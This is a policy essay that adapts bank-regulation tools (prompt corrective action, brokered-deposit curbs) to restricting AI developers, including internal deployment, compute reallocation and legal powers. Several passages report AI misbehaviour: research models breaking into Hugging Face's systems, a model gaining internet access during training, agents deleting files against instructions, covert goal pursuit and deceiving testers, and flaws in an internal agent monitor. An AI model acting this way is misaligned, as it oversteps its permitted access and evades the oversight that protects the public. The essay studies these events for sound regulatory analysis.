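Congress made many of these limits automatic because regulators had tended to choose weak measures when they were free to decide. In *Bank Supervision* (1991), the GAO, which investigates for Congress, examined 72 banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. It reported that regulators preferred to work informally with these banks, and that in about half the cases neither the capital nor the underlying problem improved. The GAO judged that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest measures.

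Prompt corrective action had its first serious test in the financial crisis. The GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) covers a period in which more than 300 banks failed, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of almost $60 billion. Between 2006 and the third quarter of 2010, 569 banks went through prompt corrective action. Every one of them that had capital deficiencies and failed from 2008 onwards caused a loss to the fund. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had not gone through the process.

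That is poor evidence for a rule meant to minimise losses, but the comparison leaves out banks that recovered, so it shows little about how many failures the rule prevented. Regulators told the GAO that the rule encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly.

The GAO's main criticism was that action often came too late. Bad loans and poor management usually appear well before a bank records enough losses to reduce its capital. More than 80 per cent of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, for more than a year on average. Regulators could have acted on what they knew, but in many cases they took no enforcement action, or took it only in the last days before the bank failed or its capital fell too low, when it might have been beyond repair.

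Of 29 experts the GAO surveyed, 23 favoured keeping the rule but modifying it. Their leading suggestions were to include a bank's risk profile in the categories, raise the ratios, and add another trigger, such as loan quality. The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's inspector general, reviewed the rule with two other inspectors general and found that regulators had applied it appropriately, but that its reliance on capital limited its effect. Kupiec (2016), in *Fixing prompt corrective action*, proposed an early-warning ratio based on nonperforming assets, mainly loans whose borrowers have stopped paying.

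Banks can also game a fixed threshold, sometimes with a regulator's help. IndyMac was a California savings bank with about $32 billion in assets. In May 2008 a regional director of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, let it count $18 million from its parent company as though the money had arrived by 31 March. This let IndyMac report itself as well capitalised for the first quarter, so it could keep taking brokered deposits without asking the FDIC for a waiver. IndyMac failed on 11 July, and later estimates put the insurance fund's loss above $10 billion. The Treasury Department's inspector general disclosed the backdating that December.

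The $18 million was about 0.06 per cent of IndyMac's assets and made almost no difference to its safety. But whether a restriction applied depended on it, and the official responsible for enforcing the threshold approved the change.

### The risk in brokered deposits

A deposit broker gathers money from savers and places it with banks, often wherever the interest rate is highest. Because the deposits are insured, the savers have little reason to ask whether the bank is sound. A weak bank that its neighbours no longer trust can therefore raise large sums quickly.

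Suppose a bank with only $5 million of capital left takes $100 million in deposits through a broker and lends it to property developers. The loans are equally likely to earn $20 million, after interest and costs, or lose $40 million, so they lose $10 million on average. The shareholders still gain $7.5 million on average, because they can lose only their remaining $5 million. If the loans fail, the insurance fund covers the other $35 million of losses, so its average loss is $17.5 million.

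The FDIC's *Unsafe and Unsound Banking Practices* (2019) also describes how brokered and high-rate deposits can endanger the bank. These deposits have sometimes been volatile because savers or their brokers moved the money when they found a better rate or heard that the bank was in trouble. It notes, however, that most banks using such deposits have done so prudently.

### Bans, waivers and interest-rate caps

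Section 1831f of Title 12 of the U.S. Code ties a bank's use of brokered deposits to its capital category. A well-capitalised bank may take them freely. An adequately capitalised bank needs a waiver, which the FDIC can grant if it finds that the deposits would not be unsafe for that bank. An undercapitalised bank may not take them at all.

Renewing a brokered deposit counts as accepting a new one, so a bank that loses its right to use brokers can keep its existing brokered deposits only until they mature, and then has to repay them. If it holds $200 million in one-year brokered deposits with maturities spread evenly over the year, it has to repay about $17 million a month.

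A bank could easily get around a ban on brokers alone by advertising a very high interest rate to attract the same savers directly, so the law also caps rates. A bank using a waiver may not pay significantly more than the going local rate on brokered deposits from its own area, or the national rate on those from elsewhere. An undercapitalised bank may not seek any deposits at rates significantly above the prevailing ones. The law treats a bank that is not well capitalised as a deposit broker itself if it solicits deposits with unusually high rates.

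### The evidence on brokered deposits

The FDIC's *Study on Core Deposits and Brokered Deposits* (2011) combined statistical work with earlier research and more than 20 official reviews of costly failures. Banks with more brokered deposits were generally more likely to fail, and their failures cost the insurance fund more. They also tended to grow faster and have more bad loans. In many of the failures, large amounts of brokered deposits had funded loans for construction and commercial property.

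These are correlations, and they may arise partly because reckless managers use brokered deposits to grow quickly. A ban would leave such managers with less money to lend, though it would not make them careful. The FDIC concluded that the law had largely stopped failing banks from adding brokered deposits in an attempt to grow their way out of trouble.

Banks replied that the law could itself cause a bank to fail. A bank that slips from well capitalised to adequately capitalised may suddenly be unable to replace its maturing deposits, and can run out of cash even if its loans are sound. This objection is strongest for banks that already depend on brokers, and the waiver partly addresses it.

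Ordinary deposits can leave a bank before brokered ones do. The National Association of Industrial Bankers' *FDIC It’s Time to Update the Definition of Brokered Deposits* describes Barnes Bank in Utah, which failed in 2010 after local newspapers reported rumours about its condition. About 30 per cent of its deposits were brokered. In ten days it lost about 15 per cent of its total deposits, all from ordinary customers. This is a single case, and the association represents banks that want looser rules, but many brokered deposits do have a fixed term that makes early withdrawal difficult. The case for the curb therefore rests more on rapid growth than on sudden withdrawals.

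The FDIC has also tried charging for the risk, proposing in October 2008 higher insurance premiums for well-capitalised banks that used brokered deposits to grow quickly. A charge lets a bank keep using these deposits where they are useful and it is willing to pay, but a bank close to failure may not care what they cost.

### Who counts as a broker

The law defines a deposit broker as anyone in the business of placing other people's deposits with banks, or of helping to place them, with listed exceptions. Congress wrote most of this in 1989, before savers could move money between banks through an app. A weak bank can now be barred from working with a financial technology company if that company counts as a broker.

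In 2020 the FDIC narrowed its definition of a deposit broker so that, for example, a company that placed deposits with only one bank no longer counted. Deloitte's *FDIC issues proposal on brokered deposit restrictions* (2024) reports that the change reduced brokered deposits by nearly $350 billion, or more than 30 per cent. Much of that money could have stayed in the same banks but no longer been classified as brokered.

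On 30 July 2024 the FDIC's board voted 3–2 to propose widening the definition again. The chairman, Martin Gruenberg, and the other Democrats thought the 2020 rule let banks take on too much risk, according to the Oklahoma Bankers Association's *FDIC proposes enlargement of deposit broker definition* (2024). Eberley (2024) told the board in *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Unsafe and Unsound Banking Practices* that the proposal would remove the exemption for companies that serve only one bank. It would also have covered anyone who proposes how to divide deposits among banks, including by algorithm. The arrangements affected included sweep deposits, in which a stockbroker moves clients' idle cash into bank accounts, as Davis Polk's *FDIC changes tack and proposes significant expansion brokered deposit rule* explains. Banks reported $1.35 trillion of brokered deposits at the end of 2023, according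 to the text of the FDIC's proposal, *Unsafe and Unsound Banking Practices*.

Both Republicans on the FDIC board voted against the proposal. One of them, Travis Hill, said the deposit market had become too complex for officials to keep deciding fairly which arrangements were brokered. The ABA Banking Journal quotes Hill as "generally skeptical" of sweeping rules that cut off a bank's funding as its condition worsens. Hill became acting chairman in January 2025, and the FDIC withdrew the proposal that March. The 2020 rule remains in force, and the FDIC made minor corrections to the brokered-deposit regulations in June 2026.

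Congress loosened the law further in the summer of 2026, when it passed a housing act that expanded an exemption for reciprocal deposits. These let a customer fully insure $1 million through one bank, which spreads the money among other banks in insured amounts and receives the same total from their customers in return. Previously a bank could exclude such deposits from its brokered total up to $5 billion or 20 per cent of its liabilities, whichever was less. The FDIC (2026) replaced this with a tiered limit that can reach $30 billion. It also opened the exemption to well-capitalised banks whose latest overall examination rating was 3 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. The new rule took effect on 1 September, according to Davis Polk's *FDIC issues Interim Final Rule on reciprocal deposits* (2026).

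Another exemption is coming for custodial deposits, which a third party opens on behalf of the money's owner. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) explains that these have counted as brokered when the third party meets the definition of a broker. EconoTimes' *FDIC Board Approves Custodial Deposit Rulemaking and 2027 Ratio Notice* (2026) reports that the FDIC's board approved a proposed rule on them under the housing act on 17 November. Some exemptions are reasonable, and in its 2011 study the FDIC considered reciprocal deposits probably less risky than most brokered ones. But banks have a strong interest in each exemption, and ICBA (2026), a trade body for community banks, had advocated the reciprocal change.

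### New features as new lines of business

An AI regulator could copy the limit on new lines of business almost directly. While a developer was repairing a serious fault, it would keep its existing products but need approval to launch new tools or features. Suppose its coding agent sometimes deletes customers' files. The developer could keep selling the agent with tighter permissions, but could not let the same model make payments until it had found out why the deletions happened. This would disrupt customers much less than withdrawing a tool, because they don't yet rely on features that haven't been released.

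The test for approval would also carry over. A feature that let customers undo the agent's actions would help the repair and should pass. A shopping assistant would have to wait, even if it looked harmless, because it would take engineers away from the repair.

Deciding what counts as new is harder for AI than for banking. A bank that starts issuing credit cards has plainly entered a new business, but a developer can put a stronger model behind an old feature and make it do things it couldn't do a week earlier. The jump in OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 scores between July and September 2026 shows how large the change can be. Bank law covers the expansion of existing business with a separate limit on growth. An AI order could similarly cover upgrades to existing features by requiring approval before the developer puts a more capable model behind a restricted feature, while allowing updates that only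 repair safeguards.

### Resellers as brokers

A deposit broker brings a bank money from savers who may never have dealt with it. Cloud marketplaces and resellers similarly bring a developer customers it has not vetted and often can't name. In both cases, the firm can grow faster than by finding customers itself, but a third party holds the information about who they are. The companies that distilled Claude took advantage of this by going through resellers.

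A graded rule for AI developers could follow the three levels of the brokered-deposit law. A developer in good standing could sell through any reseller, one with a moderate fault would need a waiver for each reseller, and one with a serious fault could sell only to customers it had checked itself. To get a waiver, the developer might have to show that the reseller verifies its customers, keeps records that investigators can search, and applies new filters immediately. A large cloud company could probably meet these conditions within days, but a website selling anonymous access could not meet them.

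Treating renewals as the brokered-deposit curbs do would be useful for slow-moving faults. A reseller could not renew its contracts, but existing ones could run until they expired, giving a hospital that buys its model through a cloud company some months to make other arrangements. That would be far too slow for a working jailbreak.

The withdrawals at Barnes Bank suggest that how customers arrive is an imperfect guide to the risk they bring. A bank that buys AI through a cloud company after weeks of legal checks is probably a safer customer than someone who signed up directly with an email address. A rule against resellers makes sense only if the developer's own checks are better than the resellers'.

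AI regulators should also expect a long argument over who counts as a reseller. A tutoring company that builds an app on a developer's API decides what pupils can do with the model, while a pure reseller passes on whatever its customers type, which gives an attacker much more freedom. An exemption like the one in the FDIC's 2020 rule would leave out any reseller that sold only one developer's models, though its customers could be as anonymous as any other reseller's. A better definition would cover any company that passes on open-ended requests from people the developer has not identified. The regulator should track those requests directly, so that changing the definition doesn't make the problem look smaller.

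### Closing off substitutes

The caps on interest rates are probably the most useful part of the bank law for someone drafting an AI order. Congress recognised that weak banks used brokers to grow fast, so it also limited the other obvious way to do that, which was to offer depositors high interest rates.

A developer barred from using resellers could likewise offer a month's free use to anyone with an email address. It would soon have many of the same anonymous customers and know even less about them, since a reseller might at least have taken a credit card number. An order barring the use of resellers should therefore also stop the developer from weakening its own identity checks or offering unusually generous terms to new users. The terms it offered before the order would be a reasonable benchmark, as prevailing interest rates are for banks.

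A developer barred from launching a browser tool could likewise pay a partner to sell one that works with its model, so the order should cover tools the developer pays for or promotes as well as those it builds. But the order cannot stop customers from building their own tools or attackers from switching to an open-weight model, just as a rate cap on one bank does not stop savers from moving their money to another.

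### Acting without an agreed ratio

Capital ratios come from accounts that follow common rules, so an outsider can check them. AI has no equivalent measure. A model's safety score depends on the prompts, the software around the model and how hard the testers try, and no one has established what score is good enough. It is hard to see how limits could begin automatically without a number to trigger them.

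The best reply is that a regulator can use events instead of a ratio. For example, limits might begin automatically if any of the following happened:

- independent testers found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, and the developer had not fixed it within 14 days
- the developer failed to report a serious incident by the legal deadline
- it released a more capable model before completing tests it had agreed to run

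An outsider could check each of these facts. In 1991 the GAO recommended a similar "tripwire system" for banks, tied to specific unsafe practices, and twenty years later it was still asking for triggers besides capital. Events like these may also let the regulator act earlier than a fall in capital would, because the harm does not have to appear in anyone's accounts first.

The automatic limits should be mild, since some triggers will be false alarms. A ban on new features and a duty to submit a repair plan within 45 days would be enough as a first step. Officials could then choose heavier restrictions to suit the fault, but would have to publish their reasons if they chose none. That would make it harder for them to rely on private talks with the developer, as bank regulators did with banks in the 1980s.

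Developers would still try to game the triggers. A developer could rerun a test until its model passed, or submit a repair late and persuade a friendly official to let it be backdated, much as IndyMac did. The rule should specify the model version, deadline and tester in advance, and someone other than the official in charge should confirm the result.

### Deposits fund a bank, but users do not fund a model in the same way

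A bank lends out its depositors' money, so a curb on brokered deposits directly limits how much risk it can take. An AI developer's users are its customers, so losing some of them reduces its income, but a developer with rich investors can keep training more capable models. A developer without such investors may save money by laying off the people who were supposed to fix the fault.

An AI restriction can also reduce misuse directly, whatever happens to the developer's income, because someone who cannot reach a model cannot misuse it. The regulator should therefore judge a limit on users by how far it reduces exposure, and should require the developer to keep its safety staff while the limit lasts. BaFin's cap on N26's new customers similarly worked by giving the bank's controls time to catch up.

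One objection to curbs on a bank's deposits is that they can destroy the bank within weeks, because it still has to repay maturing deposits that it can't replace. This objection is weaker for an AI developer. A developer that loses a customer loses future income but doesn't have to repay a large sum, so a temporary restriction is less likely to cause a sudden collapse.

An AI developer's customers may be worse off under restrictions than a bank's, though. A saver whom a weak bank turns away can put the same money in another bank that afternoon, with the same insurance, but a hospital whose software depends on one model may need months to test a replacement. An AI order therefore needs more exemptions and notice periods for customers than the brokered-deposit law does.

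### Harm to strangers, with no insurance fund

When a bank fails, its shareholders lose their money first. The insurance fund then repays insured depositors, which gives the FDIC a financial reason to step in early. A person poisoned with a model's help has probably never dealt with the developer. No comparable fund exists to pay the family, and money could not undo the harm.

Early restrictions matter more for AI than for banks because acting too late on a bank mostly costs money, while the damage from AI may be impossible to repair. An AI rule should impose its first, mild limits on weaker evidence than a bank rule would need, and lift them quickly if the evidence doesn't hold up. It should also use a different test for restricting an activity. Bank law's test is excessive risk to the institution, but an AI feature can be very profitable for the developer and still be dangerous to everyone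 else.

The developer could provide some of the missing protection. An order could require it to buy insurance or set aside money for victims, much as a bank's parent company must guarantee the bank's repair plan. A fixed sum would not cover a catastrophe, but it would pay for smaller harms, and insurers might notice weaknesses that officials had missed.

Congress also requires a review of the bank's regulator when a failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million. The regulator's inspector general generally has six months to report on why the bank failed, how well the regulator supervised it, and how to prevent a repeat. Anyone can request the report. An AI law could require the same kind of review when a serious incident involving a developer already under restriction causes deaths or injuries.

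## Risks inside the developer that outside limits do not reach

A regulator could end all sales through resellers, freeze new features and halve a developer's customer base without changing how the developer uses its own models internally. These are often models that customers can't yet buy, because frontier companies run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026).

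### Stronger models with wider access

A developer's staff often work with "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). Staff also give models more access than customers do. Customers use a metered, logged interface with limited permissions, while an internal research system may be able to run code on the company's servers and change the systems that serve the public.

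*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists "privileged tasks" that shape a developer's research or infrastructure, such as generating training data, testing models and doing safety research. A model that does these tasks badly or dishonestly could pass the fault on to its successor.

OpenAI moves a model out of its isolated research environment before public release so that staff can use it in their ordinary work. The model can then access the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Research can also involve far more agents than most customers would run. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

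Limits on customers don't restrict how the developer uses the model internally. Confinement keeps the weights on the developer's servers, where internal use already takes place. Withdrawing customers' access to fine-tuning doesn't stop the developer from training the model itself, user caps limit only the number of customers, and a staged rollout usually begins after staff have had the model for some time. The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 did cover some of Anthropic's employees, but because of their nationality rather than how they used the model.

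*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned about internal systems that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI attributed much of the activity to a research model it used only internally. A limit on customer access would not have covered that model, because no customers used it.

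### OpenAI's pauses and containment

OpenAI restricted its own internal work at least three times in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first pause, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports the second.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Staff access to an unreleased model built to work alone for long periods | New tests based on the failures, and monitoring of whole sessions |
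| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models due for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run | Stricter isolation and continuous monitoring |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and testing of its most capable models | Two further independent barriers to the internet |

The September pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job.

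OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This system would not have helped much in September if staff spent most of those hours deciding what to do. OpenAI has also addressed part of that problem by making research jobs stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

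OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how controls on a model change as it moves from research to staff use and then to release. During research, OpenAI does not rely on training to keep a model from doing harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and tests the barriers by having its strongest models keep trying to break out. A model must pass a safety review before staff can use it in their ordinary work. After that, OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on filters, monitoring and the model's behaviour.

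These measures are serious, but OpenAI set them itself and can loosen them. The evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

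### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

Internal use also affects how quickly a developer can build its next model. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed roughly fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

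METR's main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, gives 1.9, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Including other developers' models lowers the measurement to 1.4, either because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models are.

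METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

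Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers.

If the estimate is right, Anthropic could make about six months' worth of progress at the old pace during a three-month restriction on a model's customers. The model's successor might then have abilities that nobody considered when drafting the order. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

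### Where the freed computing goes

Limiting a developer's service to customers might even increase the risk inside the developer. Serving customers takes a large share of a developer's chips. An order that cuts this use frees chips that the developer has usually already committed to pay for. It can use them to train new models, run experiments or give its research agents more work. The next model may then arrive sooner, and the company may run more agents internally, while the public sees only the restricted product.

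The size of this effect depends on how the developer divided its computing beforehand. Let S be the computing that serves customers and R the computing used for research and training. If an order cuts customer use by a fraction c, and the developer moves a fraction d of the freed computing to research, then

growth in research computing = (d × c × S) / R

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between research and customer use in 2025. If a developer with an even split had to halve customer use and moved all the freed computing to research, its research computing would grow by 50 per cent. For a developer that had spent 64 per cent of its computing on research to improve its models and 19 per cent on customers, the same shift would increase research computing by about 15 per cent.

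The increase could be much larger for AI agents that do research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that AI-driven work used about 12 per cent of its research computing during one week in July. If the developer in the first example gave its agents the same share, they would have 6 units. Adding all 25 freed units would give them 31, about five times as much.

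In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose slowing AI by having developers move computing from research to customers. In one example, research to improve models gets 20 per cent of computing and customers get 51 per cent. A user cap does the reverse, so if they are right that their proposal would slow progress, a cap should speed it up, other things being equal.

Extra chips may not speed up research in proportion, since researchers also need good ideas and time to interpret results. But computing seems to matter more each year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 improvements in training methods and found that, among those needing significant resources, the computing required doubled annually. Chips that serve customers also suit reinforcement learning well, because a model in such training spends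 much of its time writing answers, as it does for customers.

### Lost revenue

Customers pay for much of a developer's computing, so an order that drives them away should still eventually leave less for research. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which more revenue pays for more computing.

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a quarter and spends all of it. If an order cuts its revenue by 20 per cent and its costs stay the same, it loses $2 billion a quarter, which it has to cover from savings or new investment.

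The developer's costs would probably stay much the same at first. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a five-year lease under which Anthropic gets more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy the chips, which arrive in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. Anthropic must pay for the lease whether it uses the chips to serve customers or train models. In the short run, the main effect of a restriction should therefore be to move chips from customers to research, provided that the developer has cash or willing investors and that the chips suit research.

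The order would free fewer chips for research at a developer that rents much of its computing on short contracts, because the developer could let those contracts lapse if customers left.

Lost revenue matters more over several years. According to Epoch AI, lenders committed nearly $50 billion for chips and data centres that Anthropic had planned when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. They were relying on future growth, though Broadcom and Google agreed to cover part of any losses. A long restriction on Anthropic's main products would make lenders more cautious, and the company would probably have to cancel or delay some of its planned computing.

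Even then, research slows only if lost revenue shrinks the developer's computing a good deal. In the example with 100 units, customers need only 25 after the cut, so research falls below its original 50 only if the developer can eventually afford fewer than 75 in total, over a quarter less than it would otherwise have had. A loss that large is plausible for a company that depends on its customers and loses half of them for years, but much less so for Google DeepMind or Meta's AI laboratory, whose parent companies have other income.

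The risk therefore depends heavily on the order's length. If the developer moves all the freed computing to research, a three-week order adds only about 3 per cent to a year's research computing. A six-month order adds 25 per cent, and may end before lost revenue has reduced the supply of chips. Restrictions of roughly six months to a year seem most likely to increase risk inside the company.

Lost revenue also slows the restricted developer more than it slows the industry. Customers who leave pay a rival instead, and the rival can use the money to buy more chips. The restricted developer might even rent its spare chips to rivals, as SpaceX already does with Anthropic and Google.

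A regulator can reduce displacement by adding a condition to the order that bars the developer from using the freed chips to build stronger models. The developer could still leave them idle, serve customers the order doesn't cover, or run safety research and monitoring. Outsiders can't yet check whether a developer complies. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has proposed publishing how it allocates computing, but during METR's assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing between capabilities and safety.

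### Theft of weights

Reducing the number of customers may make distillation harder, but it has almost no effect on the risk that someone steals a model's weights. A data centre holds the same weights whether it handles a million requests a day or a hundred million.

The number of sites matters more. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Suppose each site that holds the weights has an independent 2 per cent chance of a successful theft in a year. With n sites,

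chance of at least one theft = 1 − 0.98^n

The chance that the weights are stolen is 18.3 per cent with ten hosting sites and 7.8 per cent with four, so an order that ended hosting at six of the ten sites would more than halve the risk. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a corrupt employee of the developer could steal the weights however few sites there were, and a flaw in software that every site runs would expose all the sites.

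A user cap reduces the risk of theft only if the developer deletes the weights from sites it no longer needs. If the developer instead uses those sites for research and copies an unreleased model to them, the cap could increase the risk, because a thief would probably prefer that model to the one on sale. An order that frees up computing capacity should therefore forbid the developer from moving unreleased weights to less secure sites.

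OpenAI tightened protection of its model weights after the July incident. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) lists encryption, isolated test environments and restricted network access among the new controls. Such measures protect models that no customer has used.

### Limits on internal use

To reduce risk inside the company, an order has to specify who may use a model there and for what purposes.

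| What the order limits | Example |
|---|---|
| Staff | Only 50 named engineers may use the unreleased model, and only five may use a version without refusals |
| Agents | No more than 100 agents run at once |
| Tasks | The model may write ordinary code, but may not test its successor or edit the software that monitors it |
| Network | The model has no internet access, and a person approves any transfer of its work to other company systems |

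A limit on staff mainly deals with misuse by insiders. It does little about a model that acts badly on its own, since one engineer can start thousands of agents. Limits on agents, tasks and network access are more useful against that risk. Anthropic has discussed limiting the share of computing power available to research agents, which would also restrain displacement.

The limit on tasks is probably the hardest to draft but could do the most good. If a model has deceived its testers, it should not help test the next model until staff know why. It could still fix bugs in the company's payroll software, where deception would matter less and a person could check the result.

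An order could also make internal access depend on evidence. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, reports that OpenAI introduced a compulsory alignment test for its Astra model before wider internal use, to check whether the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A regulator could make either requirement a condition, though stopping a training run would go beyond an order that only restricts deployment and access.

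Limits on internal use make sense only for some faults. In the pathogen example, the danger comes from customers who retrain the model, and restricting the company's engineers would just slow the repair. If an agent had deleted customers' files against instructions, staff using the same agent on the company's own systems would face the same fault, and the order should cover internal use too.

### The cost to safety work

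Developers object that limits on internal use would slow safety research too. Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, argues that faster research should also serve safety, with each generation of AI helping to make the next one safer and easier to control. A ban on research agents would stop that safety work as well.

OpenAI adds that internal use reveals faults that tests miss. Staff found the problems with its long-running model while using it under monitoring. OpenAI then replayed some of those tasks to check its new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and what they missed was minor. If a regulator had barred all internal use, OpenAI might have found those problems only after release.

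This is a good argument against a ban, but OpenAI learned its lessons from limited use, and it stopped even that use when the model misbehaved. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who said the company had taken down a "well loved" system "at expense to internal acceleration". The employee thought this was a good sign for safety.

The limit may also affect fairly little safety work. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 per cent of its research computing in the July week it measured. That share may understate the amount of safety work, because reading a model's outputs closely relies more on staff time than on computing. Still, an order could exempt all of this work and leave most of the company's research computing under the limit.

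Exempting safety research would give developers a reason to relabel other research as safety. Some work improves both safety and capabilities. For example, training OpenAI's model to remember its instructions during long tasks made it better behaved and presumably more useful. Dean and Larsen would count any such work as capabilities research, which is strict but hard to evade. Under a narrowing order, a regulator could instead approve mixed projects one at a time, with a fixed amount of computing for each, and let clear safety work, such as testing safeguards and improving monitors, go ahead without approval.

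## Legal powers, drafting and checking compliance

Limits on a developer's customers or its own staff require legal authority, unless the developer agrees to them. The European Commission has a general power to restrict a model. The US government has no such power and has relied on export controls and requests. Several American proposals would create one, but only for emergencies.

### Export controls

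The Commerce Department used export-control law in June 2026 to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, identifies the directive as an "is-informed letter", which Commerce uses to notify a single company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. Such letters are suited to sudden dangers because Commerce can send them without writing a general rule or consulting the public.

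The letter's basis in export law probably explains why the directive depended on nationality, which Anthropic could not check. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This rule makes sense when a factory shares blueprints with a visiting engineer, but it is poorly suited to a jailbreak. An official who can use only export controls will tend to define the problem as one about foreigners.

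Mills is nearly right to call this the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the government dropped it before companies had to comply.

It is also debatable whether Anthropic was exporting weights. Its foreign customers sent prompts to its servers and got text back. The Commerce Department had long advised that using software remotely on an American server does not in itself export the software. A court might have found that the directive went too far, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a company has a strong reason to comply with a directive before contesting it.

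### The voluntary framework and the licensing dispute

Ten days before that directive, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models, asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The order also requires federal agencies to set up a clearing house for AI cybersecurity and issue directives to protect the government's own systems, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

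None of this lets an official restrict a model. A president can tell agencies how to use powers Congress has given them, but cannot create new powers by executive order. This order also expressly rules out mandatory licensing. OpenAI was legally free to refuse when the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers.

Critics, including Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, say the two together amount to a licensing system in all but name. Conner also points out that the government has not published the framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether a developer in the scheme may still share a model with foreign governments.

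A licence is a permission that the law requires before somebody may do something. The export directive was a licensing requirement, though only for foreigners, and the voluntary framework was not. But a developer that turns down a request under the framework knows that Commerce could send it a letter the next day, so the two powers together put more pressure on developers than either would alone. The White House is legally correct that nobody needs permission, but its denial is misleading about how a sensible company would behave.

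An ordinary licensing law provides published criteria, a deadline for the decision, written reasons and a right of appeal. Developers currently carry much of the burden of licensing without these protections, and that matters more than what the scheme is called. An openly mandatory scheme that included them could be less arbitrary than the voluntary one.

### Article 93 of the EU's AI Act

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate", a much lower threshold than an emergency. It may also ask the provider to meet its obligations under the Act or, if an official evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk.

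Under the Act, these measures are termed requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €40 billion of turnover, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion.

The power has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have used it in those four months. The Commission's AI Office may first seek agreement with the provider through a "structured dialogue". If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, unless the case is too urgent.

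Article 93 comes closer to a proper intermediate power than anything in American federal law. "Restrict" is broad enough to cover the withdrawal of fine-tuning or a freeze on new customers, and the Commission doesn't have to predict a catastrophe to act. But the article doesn't set a maximum length for a restriction or list specific measures. It also concerns a model's availability on the market, so it would be a weak basis for limiting what a developer's own staff do with an unreleased model.

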